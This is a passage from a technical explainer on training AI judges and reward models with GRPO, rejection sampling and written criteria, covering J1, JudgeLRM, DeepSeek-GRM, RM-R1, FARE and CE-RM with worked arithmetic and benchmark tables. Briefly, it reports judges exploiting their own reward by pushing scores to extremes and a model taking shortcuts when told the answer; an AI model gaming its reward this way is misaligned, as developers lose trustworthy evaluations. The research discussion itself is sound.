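In the first step, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair of answers. DeepSeekMath's training used 64 outputs per question, but judge training usually uses fewer. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled five judgments per pair for J1, and Raychev and colleagues sampled eight. In the second step, a program assigns each verdict a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

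The third step turns rewards into advantages. If judgment $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the $G$ judgments in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose five of eight verdicts are right. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right judgment gets an advantage of $0.375/0.484 = +0.77$ and each wrong one gets $-0.625/0.484 = -1.29$. Other results give different values:

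| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare correct verdict on a hard pair and strongly discourages a rare mistake on an easy one. If all eight verdicts on a pair are right, or all are wrong, the judge learns nothing from them. Easy pairs therefore waste a lot of computation. If a judge gets a pair right 95% of the time, five sampled judgments will all be right 77% of the time.

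The fourth step changes the judge's parameters. Let $q_\theta$ be the judge during the update, $q_{\text{old}}$ the version that wrote the judgments, and $q_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy. For each token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$ in judgment $j_i$, the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability under $q_\theta$ divided by the probability under $q_{\text{old}}$. Training maximises the average over many pairs of

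$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|j_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The ratio starts at 1. The objective rises when tokens in right judgments become more probable and tokens in wrong judgments become less probable. The clip function limits how much the objective can rise from one batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a right judgment stops raising the objective once it is 20% more probable than before, and a token in a wrong judgment stops once it is 20% less probable.

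Clipping only matters if training updates the judge several times on the same batch of judgments. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) split each batch into four smaller ones, so the judge had already changed by the second update. DeepSeekMath's training used one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect.

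The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from the reference copy. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04. Whitehouse and colleagues used 0.01 for their smaller judge and zero for the larger one, and Liu, Yu and colleagues also used zero. Developers can do without the penalty, possibly because a judge is trained on fixed labels, which, unlike a learned reward model, do not become less reliable as the model in training drifts.

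GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage. If the judge correctly spots an arithmetic error in answer B but still names B the winner, the update makes both the correct observation and the verdict less probable. Such misplaced penalties should average out over many judgments if good observations lead to right verdicts more often than to wrong ones.

### Rewarding scores that are nearly right

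A pairwise verdict is either right or wrong, but a pointwise judge's score can be close to the right one. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained judges to give whole-number scores from 0 to 9, using a larger model's score $s$ as the truth. A judge that gave the score $\hat{s}$ received

$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if its output contained no valid score. If the reference score is 7, a judge earns 1 for a 7, 0.99 for a 6 and 0.69 for a 2.

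Normalisation can cancel the partial credit for a near miss. Suppose five of eight judgments give exactly 7 and three give 6. The rewards take only two values, so the advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29, as if the near misses had been complete failures. The size of an error affects the advantages only when the group contains errors of different sizes.

A single malformed output has the opposite effect. In a group with five exact scores, two near misses and one invalid output, the advantages are +0.38 for each exact score, +0.36 for each near miss and −2.65 for the invalid output. The group therefore trains the judge almost entirely to produce a valid score, and very little to choose 7 over 6.

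This may help explain the experiment's results. After the judges had learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning, 5–10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated endlessly. At those rates, between a third and more than half of all groups of eight would contain at least one malformed output. GRPO reduced the rate to below 1%, and Liu and colleagues found that the improvement from GRPO came mainly from better formatting.

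### When a consistency bonus cancels out

If the answers are in random order, a judge that always picks the first one will be right about half the time, so rewarding each verdict separately still rewards this position bias. Raychev and colleagues tried to discourage it with a bonus. Their judge assessed each pair eight times in each order, and if most verdicts were correct in both orders, every correct verdict earned a reward of 2 instead of 1.

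The bonus had almost no effect on the updates, for a reason that the researchers themselves worked out. Let $a_i$ be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with mean $\bar{a}$ and standard deviation $s_a$ in the group. All right verdicts in the group receive the same multiple $c$, which is either 1 or 2, so $r_i = c\,a_i$ and

$$A_i = \frac{c\,a_i - c\,\bar{a}}{c\,s_a} = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{s_a}.$$

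The $c$ disappears. With five right verdicts out of eight, rewards of 2 and 0 have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.968, which again gives +0.77 and −1.29. The bonus affects the result only through a tiny constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

A variant called Dr. GRPO, which Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With this variant, the bonus would double the size of the update. It would still be the same for every correct verdict in a group, and would mostly give extra weight to pairs that the judge already handles well.

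The same arithmetic applies to one of kalomaze's ideas, making correct verdicts worth more as the judge's accuracy across the whole batch improved. The same factor multiplies the reward for every correct verdict in a group, so normalisation removes its effect, except where it changes the weight of correctness relative to separate bonuses for format and length. kalomaze had not rigorously tested whether the scaling helped.

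A consistency reward provides a training signal if two correct verdicts in the same group can receive different rewards. One way to do this is to match each judgment with another that sees the same two answers in reverse order, and give a reward of 1 only if both judgments are correct. Suppose the judge is correct with probability $p$ when the better answer comes first and $q$ when it comes second. Ordinary rewards average $(p+q)/2$, while the matched reward averages $pq$ if the two judgments are sampled separately. A judge that always picks the first answer has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so its ordinary reward averages 0.5, the same as that of a judge that guesses at random. Its matched reward is 0, while the random judge's averages 0.25, so the matched reward discourages position bias.

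Whitehouse and colleagues tested a reward that the judge receives only when it is right in both orders of a pair of responses. They put both orders in the same training batch so that a program could compare the verdicts.

### How Whitehouse and colleagues built J1

J1 was trained on the same 22,000 constructed answer pairs as EvalPlanner. About 17,000 used real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In these pairs, the worse answer was a reply to an altered version of the request, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The other 5,000 used problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and the worse answer was a model's attempt that reached the wrong result.

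The researchers trained judges from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The main version is pairwise, and its reasoning settled at about 500 tokens during training. This version learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the two answers before deciding.

A pointwise version gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed. There were no scores to train it on, so the researchers used the pairs. The judge scores the two answers separately, and both judgments earn a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. Because only the order of the scores matters, the judge can develop its own scale.

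### J1's results on benchmarks

The main comparison uses PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark with two parts. PPE Preference contains about 10,200 pairs in which a person chose between two chatbot answers. PPE Correctness contains about 12,700 pairs in which one answer is known to be right. Averaged over the two parts, the 70B version of J1 scored 69.6% and EvalPlanner scored 67.9%. Since EvalPlanner was trained on the same pairs as J1, but with DPO, this is fairly good evidence for online training.

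The table gives results for the 70B judges and for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. "R1-distilled" is a 70B Llama model trained to imitate R1's reasoning on 800,000 examples. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders of the two responses.

| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
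|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, not trained as a judge | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| R1-distilled | 66.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 54.6 |
| EvalPlanner | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| J1 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

Nearly all of the 70B J1 judge's improvement on PPE came from the questions with known answers. On human preferences, it gained only 0.4 points over the untrained Llama model, which is within the sampling error for a test of that size. DeepSeek's 27B scalar reward model, trained on 237,000 pairs, did better on preferences, scoring 68.3%. The small J1 gained 3.9 points on preferences and 4.5 on correctness. EvalPlanner's 8B version scored slightly below the untrained model on both.

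Some of the differences come from only a few examples. FollowBenchEval, which tests instructions with several constraints, has 205 pairs, so J1's lead over EvalPlanner there is eight pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of difficult GPT-4o answers, and J1's lead there is twelve pairs.

DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than J1 on every benchmark in the table except RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that R1 is stronger on verifiable tasks and J1 on non-verifiable ones. The RewardBench categories support this: J1 scored 90.1% on difficult chat questions and 91.9% on safety, compared with 83.6% and 86.4% for R1, while R1 led on reasoning. But the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, which may have favored J1 there, and R1 led by 1.7 points on PPE's human preferences, which are also non-verifiable. The results better support a different conclusion, that J1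 came fairly close to a model almost ten times its size.

### What the J1 ablations show

The researchers varied the recipe for the 8B judge one part at a time. They got the best overall results by giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, with no other rewards or penalties. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts left the PPE score almost unchanged and raised the JudgeBench score from 42.0% to 44.9%, but lowered the scores on RM-Bench from 73.4% to 70.8% and on FollowBenchEval from 48.3% to 42.0%.

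These changes are hard to attribute to the penalty. Standard GRPO normalisation subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so it produces the same advantages whether every wrong verdict receives −1 or 0. In a group of eight verdicts with five right, each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.77 in both cases. Unless the penalty varied between wrong verdicts, the two versions had the same training signal, and the differences in their scores mostly reflect chance variation between runs. That variation would be large enough to explain most of the differences in the other ablations as well.

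Adding a reward for correct formatting changed no benchmark score by more than two points. A prompt that told the judge to plan its evaluation first, as EvalPlanner does, changed no score by more than about two points, which makes it less likely that J1's prompt explains why it beat EvalPlanner. Asking the judge for two scores instead of a verdict also made little difference. Removing the KL penalty changed the scores on both parts of PPE by half a point or less, but lowered the RM-Bench score by 3.6 points. A bonus for more varied wording made the judge's outputs longer and more repetitive.

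The effects on position bias are larger, as the next table shows for PPE Correctness. A pairwise verdict "flips" if it changes when the two answers swap places, and a pointwise judge "ties" if it gives both answers the same score. The middle column shows how often a pairwise judge was right in both orders, or a pointwise judge gave the better answer a higher score.

| Judge | Consistently right | Flips or ties |
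|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| 8B pairwise, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| 8B pairwise, rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| 70B pairwise, both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% |

Training on both orders barely reduced flips on this benchmark. Rewarding only consistent verdicts reduced them by 8 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point when the judge saw each pair in a single order.

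Part of the pointwise judge's large advantage in this table comes from how the comparison counts errors. A pairwise judge that flips is right in one of the two orders, while a pointwise judge that ties gets no credit. If each tie counts as half right, the 8B pointwise judge scores 58.5%, and the consistency-trained pairwise judge averages 58.3% over the two orders. At 70B, the figures are 71.9% for pointwise and 72.6% for pairwise. The two formats are about equally accurate and differ mainly in what happens when the judge is unsure. A tie shows that the judge has no preference, but a developer who runs a pairwise judge in only one order can't see that its verdict would have flipped.

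Averaging 32 sampled scores per answer reduced ties and raised the 70B pointwise judge from 57.8% to 70.0% on PPE overall. A vote over 32 verdicts raised the pairwise judge only from 69.6% to 70.4%. Much of the pointwise judge's apparent weakness with a single score came from scores too coarse to separate two answers.

### Two other judges trained with GRPO

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed reward. Its judge scores both answers from 1 to 10, and those scores are compared with GPT-4's. The judge earns 2 points for ranking the answers in the same order as GPT-4 and loses 1.5 for reversing them. It earns more points for valid formatting, for scores close to GPT-4's, and for a gap between the two scores at least as large as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 5, a judge that gives 8 and 5 earns 4.2, one that gives 7 and 5 earns 3.6, and one that gives 5 and 8 gets −0.5.

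JudgeLRM trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on this reward, without supervised fine-tuning first. The 7B judge agreed with GPT-4's labels 83.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the same Qwen model trained with supervised fine-tuning instead. The gap was wider on PandaLM, a test with human labels, where the two scored 78.3% and 73.6%. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human labels slightly more often, at 78.7%, but the 7B judge had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 75.1 compared with 72.5.

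Without the points for close scores and large gaps, JudgeLRM's agreement on PandaLM fell to 75.8%, so those points seem to have helped. Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning left agreement unchanged but reduced F1 by almost four points. Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps most where judging requires reasoning, because JudgeLRM's lead over the fine-tuned model was larger in such categories, but this trend is based on only five categories.

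In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their judge on a small set of examples before reinforcement learning. They started from 10,000 preference pairs, kept those that the judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, removed near-duplicates and checked the labels. That left 707 pairs, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. Fine-tuning an 8B Llama 3 model on these examples alone raised its RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%, about half the improvement achieved by the full method, which also used human preferences from HelpSteer2 and reached 84.1%.

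A scalar reward model built from the same Llama model and data scored 83.9%, so written reasoning gave this model only a tiny advantage. The advantage was larger with a 7B Qwen2.5 model, which scored 85.3% with written reasoning and 77.3% as a scalar reward model. These results do not show the effect of GRPO alone, because Huang and colleagues tried both an offline method based on DPO and an online one based on GRPO, and reported the better result.

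For the GRPO reward, the judge also had to rate how strongly it preferred the winner, on a scale from 1 to 3. J1 kept the scale this short because the judge tended to push its scores to the extremes during training, which suggests that a judge can also exploit the details of its own reward.

### Whether a judge needs reinforcement learning

Salesforce researchers built a strong family of judges, called FARE, without reinforcement learning. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argued that it is expensive and somewhat brittle, and that this had led other groups to train on small datasets for a single kind of judging. They focused on data instead and assembled 2.5 million examples, more than a hundred times as many as J1 had. The FARE judges learned five tasks: comparing two answers, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference,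 checking an answer without one, and giving a score.

About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. The researchers generated the rest in two ways. For tool use, a program inserted errors, such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type, into correct function calls. For questions with known answers, 12 models wrote up to 20 responses to each question, and the researchers sorted these into right and wrong.

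FARE's training uses rejection sampling, which works much like STaR. The judge writes four judgments of each example and learns to reproduce a correct one chosen at random. Each round of FARE's training continues from the updated judge, whereas STaR restarts from the original model.

Rejection sampling ignores wrong judgments, whereas GRPO penalises them. If all four judgments of an example are wrong, rejection sampling drops the example. It gives an example the judge always gets right the same weight as one it gets right once, although GRPO would learn nothing from the first. It also often trains on lucky guesses, because a judge that guesses at random between two verdicts will get at least one of four right 94% of the time. GRPO rewards lucky guesses too, but it penalises the same poor reasoning whenever the guess is wrong.

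FARE's larger judge, with 20 billion parameters, still scored 64.3% on JudgeBench and 74.4% on PPE Correctness, ahead of the 70B J1 on both. When Xu and colleagues used FARE to check another model's answers against references during training, that model did up to 14.1% better than one whose answers were checked by matching text.

The comparison with J1 is weak evidence about the training method, however, because FARE began with stronger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the starting point for the larger judge, already scored 59.4% on JudgeBench and 71.7% on PPE Correctness. FARE's training added 4.9 and 2.7 points, while J1's added 11.4 and 7.2 to a weaker model. The 8B FARE judge scored slightly lower on PPE Correctness than Qwen3-8B without judge training, though Xu and colleagues had deliberately aimed for judges that do little or no lengthy reasoning. The clearest gains were in judging when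 a model should use a tool, where the 20B judge rose from 61.3% to 76.7%, slightly above GPT-5. Broad training data seems to have helped most with a task that the original models did badly.

Experiments that hold more constant tend to favour reinforcement learning. J1 beat EvalPlanner on the same pairs, and JudgeLRM beat the fine-tuned version of the same model. In Raychev and colleagues' test of a 4B judge, GRPO did far better than imitating a larger model's reasoning. None of these experiments tested rejection sampling at a scale close to FARE's.

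Reinforcement learning may matter less once a judge has good reasoning to imitate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, GRPO did little more than fix the output format of judges that had already been trained to imitate such reasoning. Judges trained with GRPO alone were less useful for training policies than those that had imitated reasoning first.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B judge with supervised fine-tuning on explicit criteria, then DPO to make it ignore features such as length and order, then GRPO to make its pointwise scores agree with its pairwise verdicts. The full judge agreed with PandaLM's human labels 76.8% of the time, up from 69.6% for the original model. When they left out one stage at a time, agreement was 74.1% without supervised fine-tuning, 75.7% without DPO and 74.5% without GRPO, so each stage helped but none accounted for most of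 the gain.

### GRPO compared with PPO

GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an earlier form of online reinforcement learning. PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward an unfinished output will earn, and uses these predictions to give different parts of the output different advantages. But the critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward arrives only at the end. DeepSeekMath replaced the critic with the average reward of the group.

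In November 2026, Wei and colleagues at Scale AI published a comparison of the two methods based on more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The runs covered simulated control problems, mathematics questions and agent tasks in a computer terminal, but none trained a judge.

The result depended mainly on batch size, the number of outputs used in each update. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 outputs per update, while GRPO led or tied with 1,024 or more. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

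To explain this, the researchers looked at how closely each update points in the direction that would really improve the model. For a batch of $B$ outputs, they approximate the expected cosine of the angle between the two directions as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $\nu$ measures noise and $c$ is the highest value that the method can reach with unlimited data. A critic reduces noise, but if its predictions are wrong it can also lower $c$. With invented values of $c = 0.7$ and $\nu = 300$ for PPO, and $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}200$ for GRPO, PPO is better with 100 outputs (0.35 to 0.25) and GRPO with 10,000 (0.85 to 0.69). The values cross at a batch of about 1,080. Versions of PPO that relied less on the critic's predictions generally kept up with GRPO for longer.

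Which method needs less computation also depends on the number of outputs per update. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 outputs matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours versus 342). At 2,048 outputs, GRPO did as well as PPO with 18–29% less computation.

These thresholds may not apply to judges. Raychev and colleagues used 16 prompts with eight judgments each, or 128 judgments per step. PPO led at that size on the terminal tasks, but those tasks ran for dozens of turns, and longer tasks favour PPO. A judgment is a single piece of text, which makes it more like a mathematics answer, and on mathematics one version of PPO had already lost its lead at a size of 256. However, a judge can be right half the time by guessing, which adds noise that mathematics questions mostly lack and might make a critic more useful.

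## Judges that write their own criteria, and the cost of each judgment

J1 learned to list criteria before comparing two answers, although its reward depended only on the verdict. Other researchers have made criteria an explicit part of the judge's output and trained the judge to write better ones. But a judge may have to write its criteria and reasoning hundreds of thousands of times in one training run, so researchers have also looked for ways to reach the same verdicts with less text or none.

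### When self-written criteria help

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether criteria help an ordinary prompted judge. They used RewardBench's difficult chat questions (Chat Hard) and PPE's test of following precise instructions (IFEval). GPT-4o wrote criteria and scored the answers four times for each question, and the researchers kept only the criteria that had led to the correct verdict. They then compared judges given no criteria, judges using criteria the judges had written themselves, and judges given the filtered criteria.

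| Judge | Criteria | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Gemma gained almost five points on Chat Hard from its own unfiltered criteria, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that self-written criteria barely help until someone filters them holds for GPT-4o but not for Gemma.

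This filter does not work on new answers because it requires knowing the correct verdict in advance. Some of its benefit may also be circular, since a criterion can pass the filter just by describing something the better answer happens to contain. Still, the result suggested training a judge to write useful criteria without being told the verdict.

### How DeepSeek-GRM learned to write criteria

DeepSeek-GRM starts from four general criteria in its prompt, such as usefulness and relevance. It adds criteria specific to the question, gives each a percentage weight, analyses the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call it pointwise because every answer gets its own score, but the judge reads all the answers together. Its accuracy hardly changed when it read a whole list of answers instead of two at a time.

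The first training stage, rejective fine-tuning, resembles the rejection sampling used for FARE. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each set of answers three times. The researchers discarded judgments that reached the wrong verdict, and dropped sets that the model judged correctly all three times, because they were too easy. They also tried telling the model which answer was best and keeping its judgment if the scores agreed. In some of these hinted judgments, the model took shortcuts in its analysis, especially on reasoning questions. The researchers then trained Gemma-2-27B on the 186,000 surviving judgments and about 1.07 million ordinary instruction-following examples.

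The second stage trains the judge with GRPO on 237,000 examples, sampling four judgments for each. The reward is +1 if the judge scores the answer labelled best strictly higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise, so a tie for the top score counts as an error. If there is only one answer, the reward is +1 for correctly marking it as right or wrong. The criteria receive no separate reward.

Liu and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.08, twice the value used for DeepSeekMath. With weaker penalties, their judge tended to collapse on some benchmark subsets, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness. Training for the larger J1 judge, by contrast, used no KL penalty.

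Once DeepSeek-GRM was trained, the researchers gave its criteria to GPT-4o, which then scored 78.1 on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval, slightly better than with the filtered criteria. DeepSeek-GRM had written its criteria without knowing the correct verdicts, so this result is the best evidence that it learned something about choosing criteria as well as applying them. But GPT-4o scored only about two points higher on each test than it did with no criteria.

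### Adding up votes, and filtering them

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers several times, with new criteria each time, and add up the scores. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four judgments give two answers the scores (1, 5), (5, 6), (4, 8) and (7, 6). The totals are 17 and 25, so the second answer wins, although the first scored higher in one judgment. Adding also makes the scores finer, because a single judgment scores an answer from 1 to 10, while 32 judgments can give it any total from 32 to 320.

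The researchers trained another model to filter the judgments. It scores how likely each written judgment is to be correct, and only the half with the highest scores count. In the example, it keeps (1, 5) and (4, 8), for totals of 5 and 13. The margin is still eight points, but it now comes from two judgments instead of four.

The same thing happens in a coding example, where two programs compute a number sequence and one adds a stray term. DeepSeek-GRM judged the pair three times. One judgment mistakenly marked both programs wrong and gave each an 8. The other two scored the correct program higher, 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so it won 27 to 20 in total. The filter rated the mistaken judgment −15.8 and the others 1.3 and 1.7.

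The next table shows the average score over RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. "Most probable judgment" means that the judge always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling randomly.

| Judgments | DeepSeek-GRM | Without written criteria | With filtered votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable judgment | 69.9 | 67.5 | – |
| 1 sampled | 67.9 | – | – |
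| 8 sampled | 70.6 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| 32 sampled | 71.0 | – | 72.8 |

Voting over 32 sampled judgments scores 3.1 points higher than a single sampled judgment. About two-thirds of that gain only makes up for the random sampling that voting requires, because the most probable judgment already scores 69.9. Compared with that judgment, 32 votes add 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter, and require generating 32 times as much text. The filter is a scalar reward model, so the best result combines written judgments with scalar scoring.

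Voting also can't help a judge that does no better than guessing. On PPE's programming questions, DeepSeek-GRM picked the correct answer 50.1% of the time without voting and 49.9% with 32 votes. A scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained on largely the same comparisons scored 68.8%.

### Where DeepSeek-GRM's gains come from

Written criteria added 2.4 points with the most probable judgment and 2.6 points with eight votes. Compared with the most probable judgment, eight votes added 0.7 points with criteria and 0.5 without them. This small difference is little evidence that varied criteria make voting more effective. Liu and colleagues had expected them to, because each set leads the judge to consider the answers from a different angle.

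The benefits of the two training stages partly overlap. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score of a model trained only on general instruction data from 66.1 to 68.7, fine-tuning on the filtered judgments alone raised it to 68.8, and doing both raised it to 69.9. Removing the mathematics data unexpectedly lowered the judge's score on Chat Hard from 78.3 to 70.4.

DeepSeek-GRM's most probable judgment scored an average of 1.3 points higher than the scalar model across all four benchmarks, but the results varied widely. The scalar model led by 66.7 to 59.8 on PPE Correctness, while DeepSeek-GRM led by 69.0 to 57.9 on RMB, mostly because the scalar model did badly on harmlessness. When given the correct answer, DeepSeek-GRM scored 91.6 on PPE Correctness. It could compare an answer with a known solution but often couldn't find the solution itself.

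DeepSeek-GRM can also write a sensible criterion and then fail to apply it. In one case, a user complains that a list of cryptocurrency prices is out of date. The first answer says it has no live data and explains where to find prices, while the second gives new figures. The judge gave accurate live prices a weight of 30% and credited the second answer for them, although it could not check them. It still scored the first answer higher, 7 to 5, which is wrong according to the benchmark. Many people would probably agree with the judge, since the second answer's prices may well be made up.

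Liu and colleagues also argue that voting can raise a judge's scores more than increasing the model's size. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes and 89.8 with eight filtered votes, compared with 88.4 for a single judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version. But the larger judges had no reinforcement learning and trained on only 50,000 filtered judgments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The 671-billion-parameter model also uses only some of its parameters for each token, so 32 judgments from the smaller model probably take more computation than one from the larger.

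### RM-R1 and the choice between criteria and solutions

DeepSeek-GRM's weakness on questions with known answers suggests that writing criteria is not always the best first step. The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies the question. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them, and compares the two answers. For mathematics, code and other reasoning questions, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution.

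The judges started as Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 8,700 examples of reasoning that explained why the preferred answer was better, and the judges learned to imitate them. The judges were then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues tested each part of the recipe on RewardBench with the 32B model. The original model scored 85.8, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5. Also asking the model for written criteria raised the score to 90.1, and then sorting questions into chat and reasoning raised it to 90.8. Adding the imitation stage before reinforcement learning brought it to 91.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, but it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The other three changes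 each added only 0.6 or 0.7 points, which could be chance.

A comparison with answer-only judges says more about written reasoning. All the judges in the next table started from the same 32B model.

| Training data | What the judge learned | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,000 examples | Verdicts only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| About 9,000 examples | Reasoning and verdicts, by imitation | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
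| All | Verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| All | Imitated reasoning, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| All | Imitated reasoning, then GRPO | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The reasoning judges have almost no advantage on RewardBench but lead by five to seven points on RMB. The fairest comparison is between the two judges trained on about 9,000 examples, because both learned by imitation from the same questions. However, the reasoning judge was trained on pages of analysis from stronger models, o3 and Claude, while the other was given only the letter of the answer. Its 2.6-point lead may therefore come partly from knowledge contained in that analysis. With all the data, the 3.8-point gap also includes the effect of reinforcement learning, which the answer-only judges did not have.

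Model size matters too. The 32B judge averaged 81.2, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which has 70 billion parameters. The 7B judge scored 73.9, lower than an 8B scalar model at 77.5. A small model may not reason well enough to benefit from writing its own criteria. In a separate test with a 14B model, accuracy rose as the researchers raised the judge's output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens, but they did not train a policy in this test.

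In one example, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained with reinforcement learning alone preferred a long, tidy list. RM-R1, which also went through the imitation stage, gave accuracy 40% of the weight, objected to items on the list such as vision loss, and chose the other answer, which was labelled better. But the objection is partly wrong, because sickle-cell disease can cause vision loss by damaging the retina. A reward for the verdict would reinforce that error along with the rest of the judgment.

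### Giving every answer the same criteria

A judge that writes its criteria after reading the answers may hold different answers to different standards. For example, it might reward one essay for vivid examples and mark another down for being long, although both are long and have vivid examples. This does little harm if the judge reads all the answers together, as DeepSeek-GRM does, but it can distort the rewards if the judge scores each answer separately.

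Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, tested this by having Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, score answers one at a time. The model scored them directly, with criteria it wrote separately for each answer, or with one set of criteria it wrote from the question alone and used for every answer.

| Criteria | RewardBench (2 answers) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
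| None requested | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Separate for each answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Shared by all answers | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

The advantage of shared criteria over separate ones grows from 0.3 points with two answers to 1.5 with six. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways too, but the increase makes sense. Unlike GPT-4o in the earlier test, Qwen3-Max benefited from its own criteria without filtering.

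Hu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge, CE-RM-4B, to work with shared criteria. A reward for the final verdict alone can't distinguish bad criteria from good criteria badly applied, so they rewarded the two steps separately. For each question, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate the better answer twice and the worse answer twice, producing 20 pieces of text.

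Let $s^{+}_{1}, s^{+}_{2}$ be the better answer's scores under one set of criteria and $s^{-}_{1}, s^{-}_{2}$ the worse answer's. The reward for the criteria is the share of comparisons that come out right:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\mathbb{1}\left(s^{+}_{j} > s^{-}_{k}\right).$$

Suppose the better answer gets scores of 8 and 7, and the worse one gets 6 and 7.5. Three of the four comparisons are right, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. Each evaluation's reward is the share of its own comparisons that are right. The 8 is higher than both of the worse answer's scores, so that evaluation gets 1, while the 7 is higher than only one, so that evaluation gets 0.5. GRPO then compares rewards separately among criteria, among evaluations of the better answer, and among evaluations of the worse answer.

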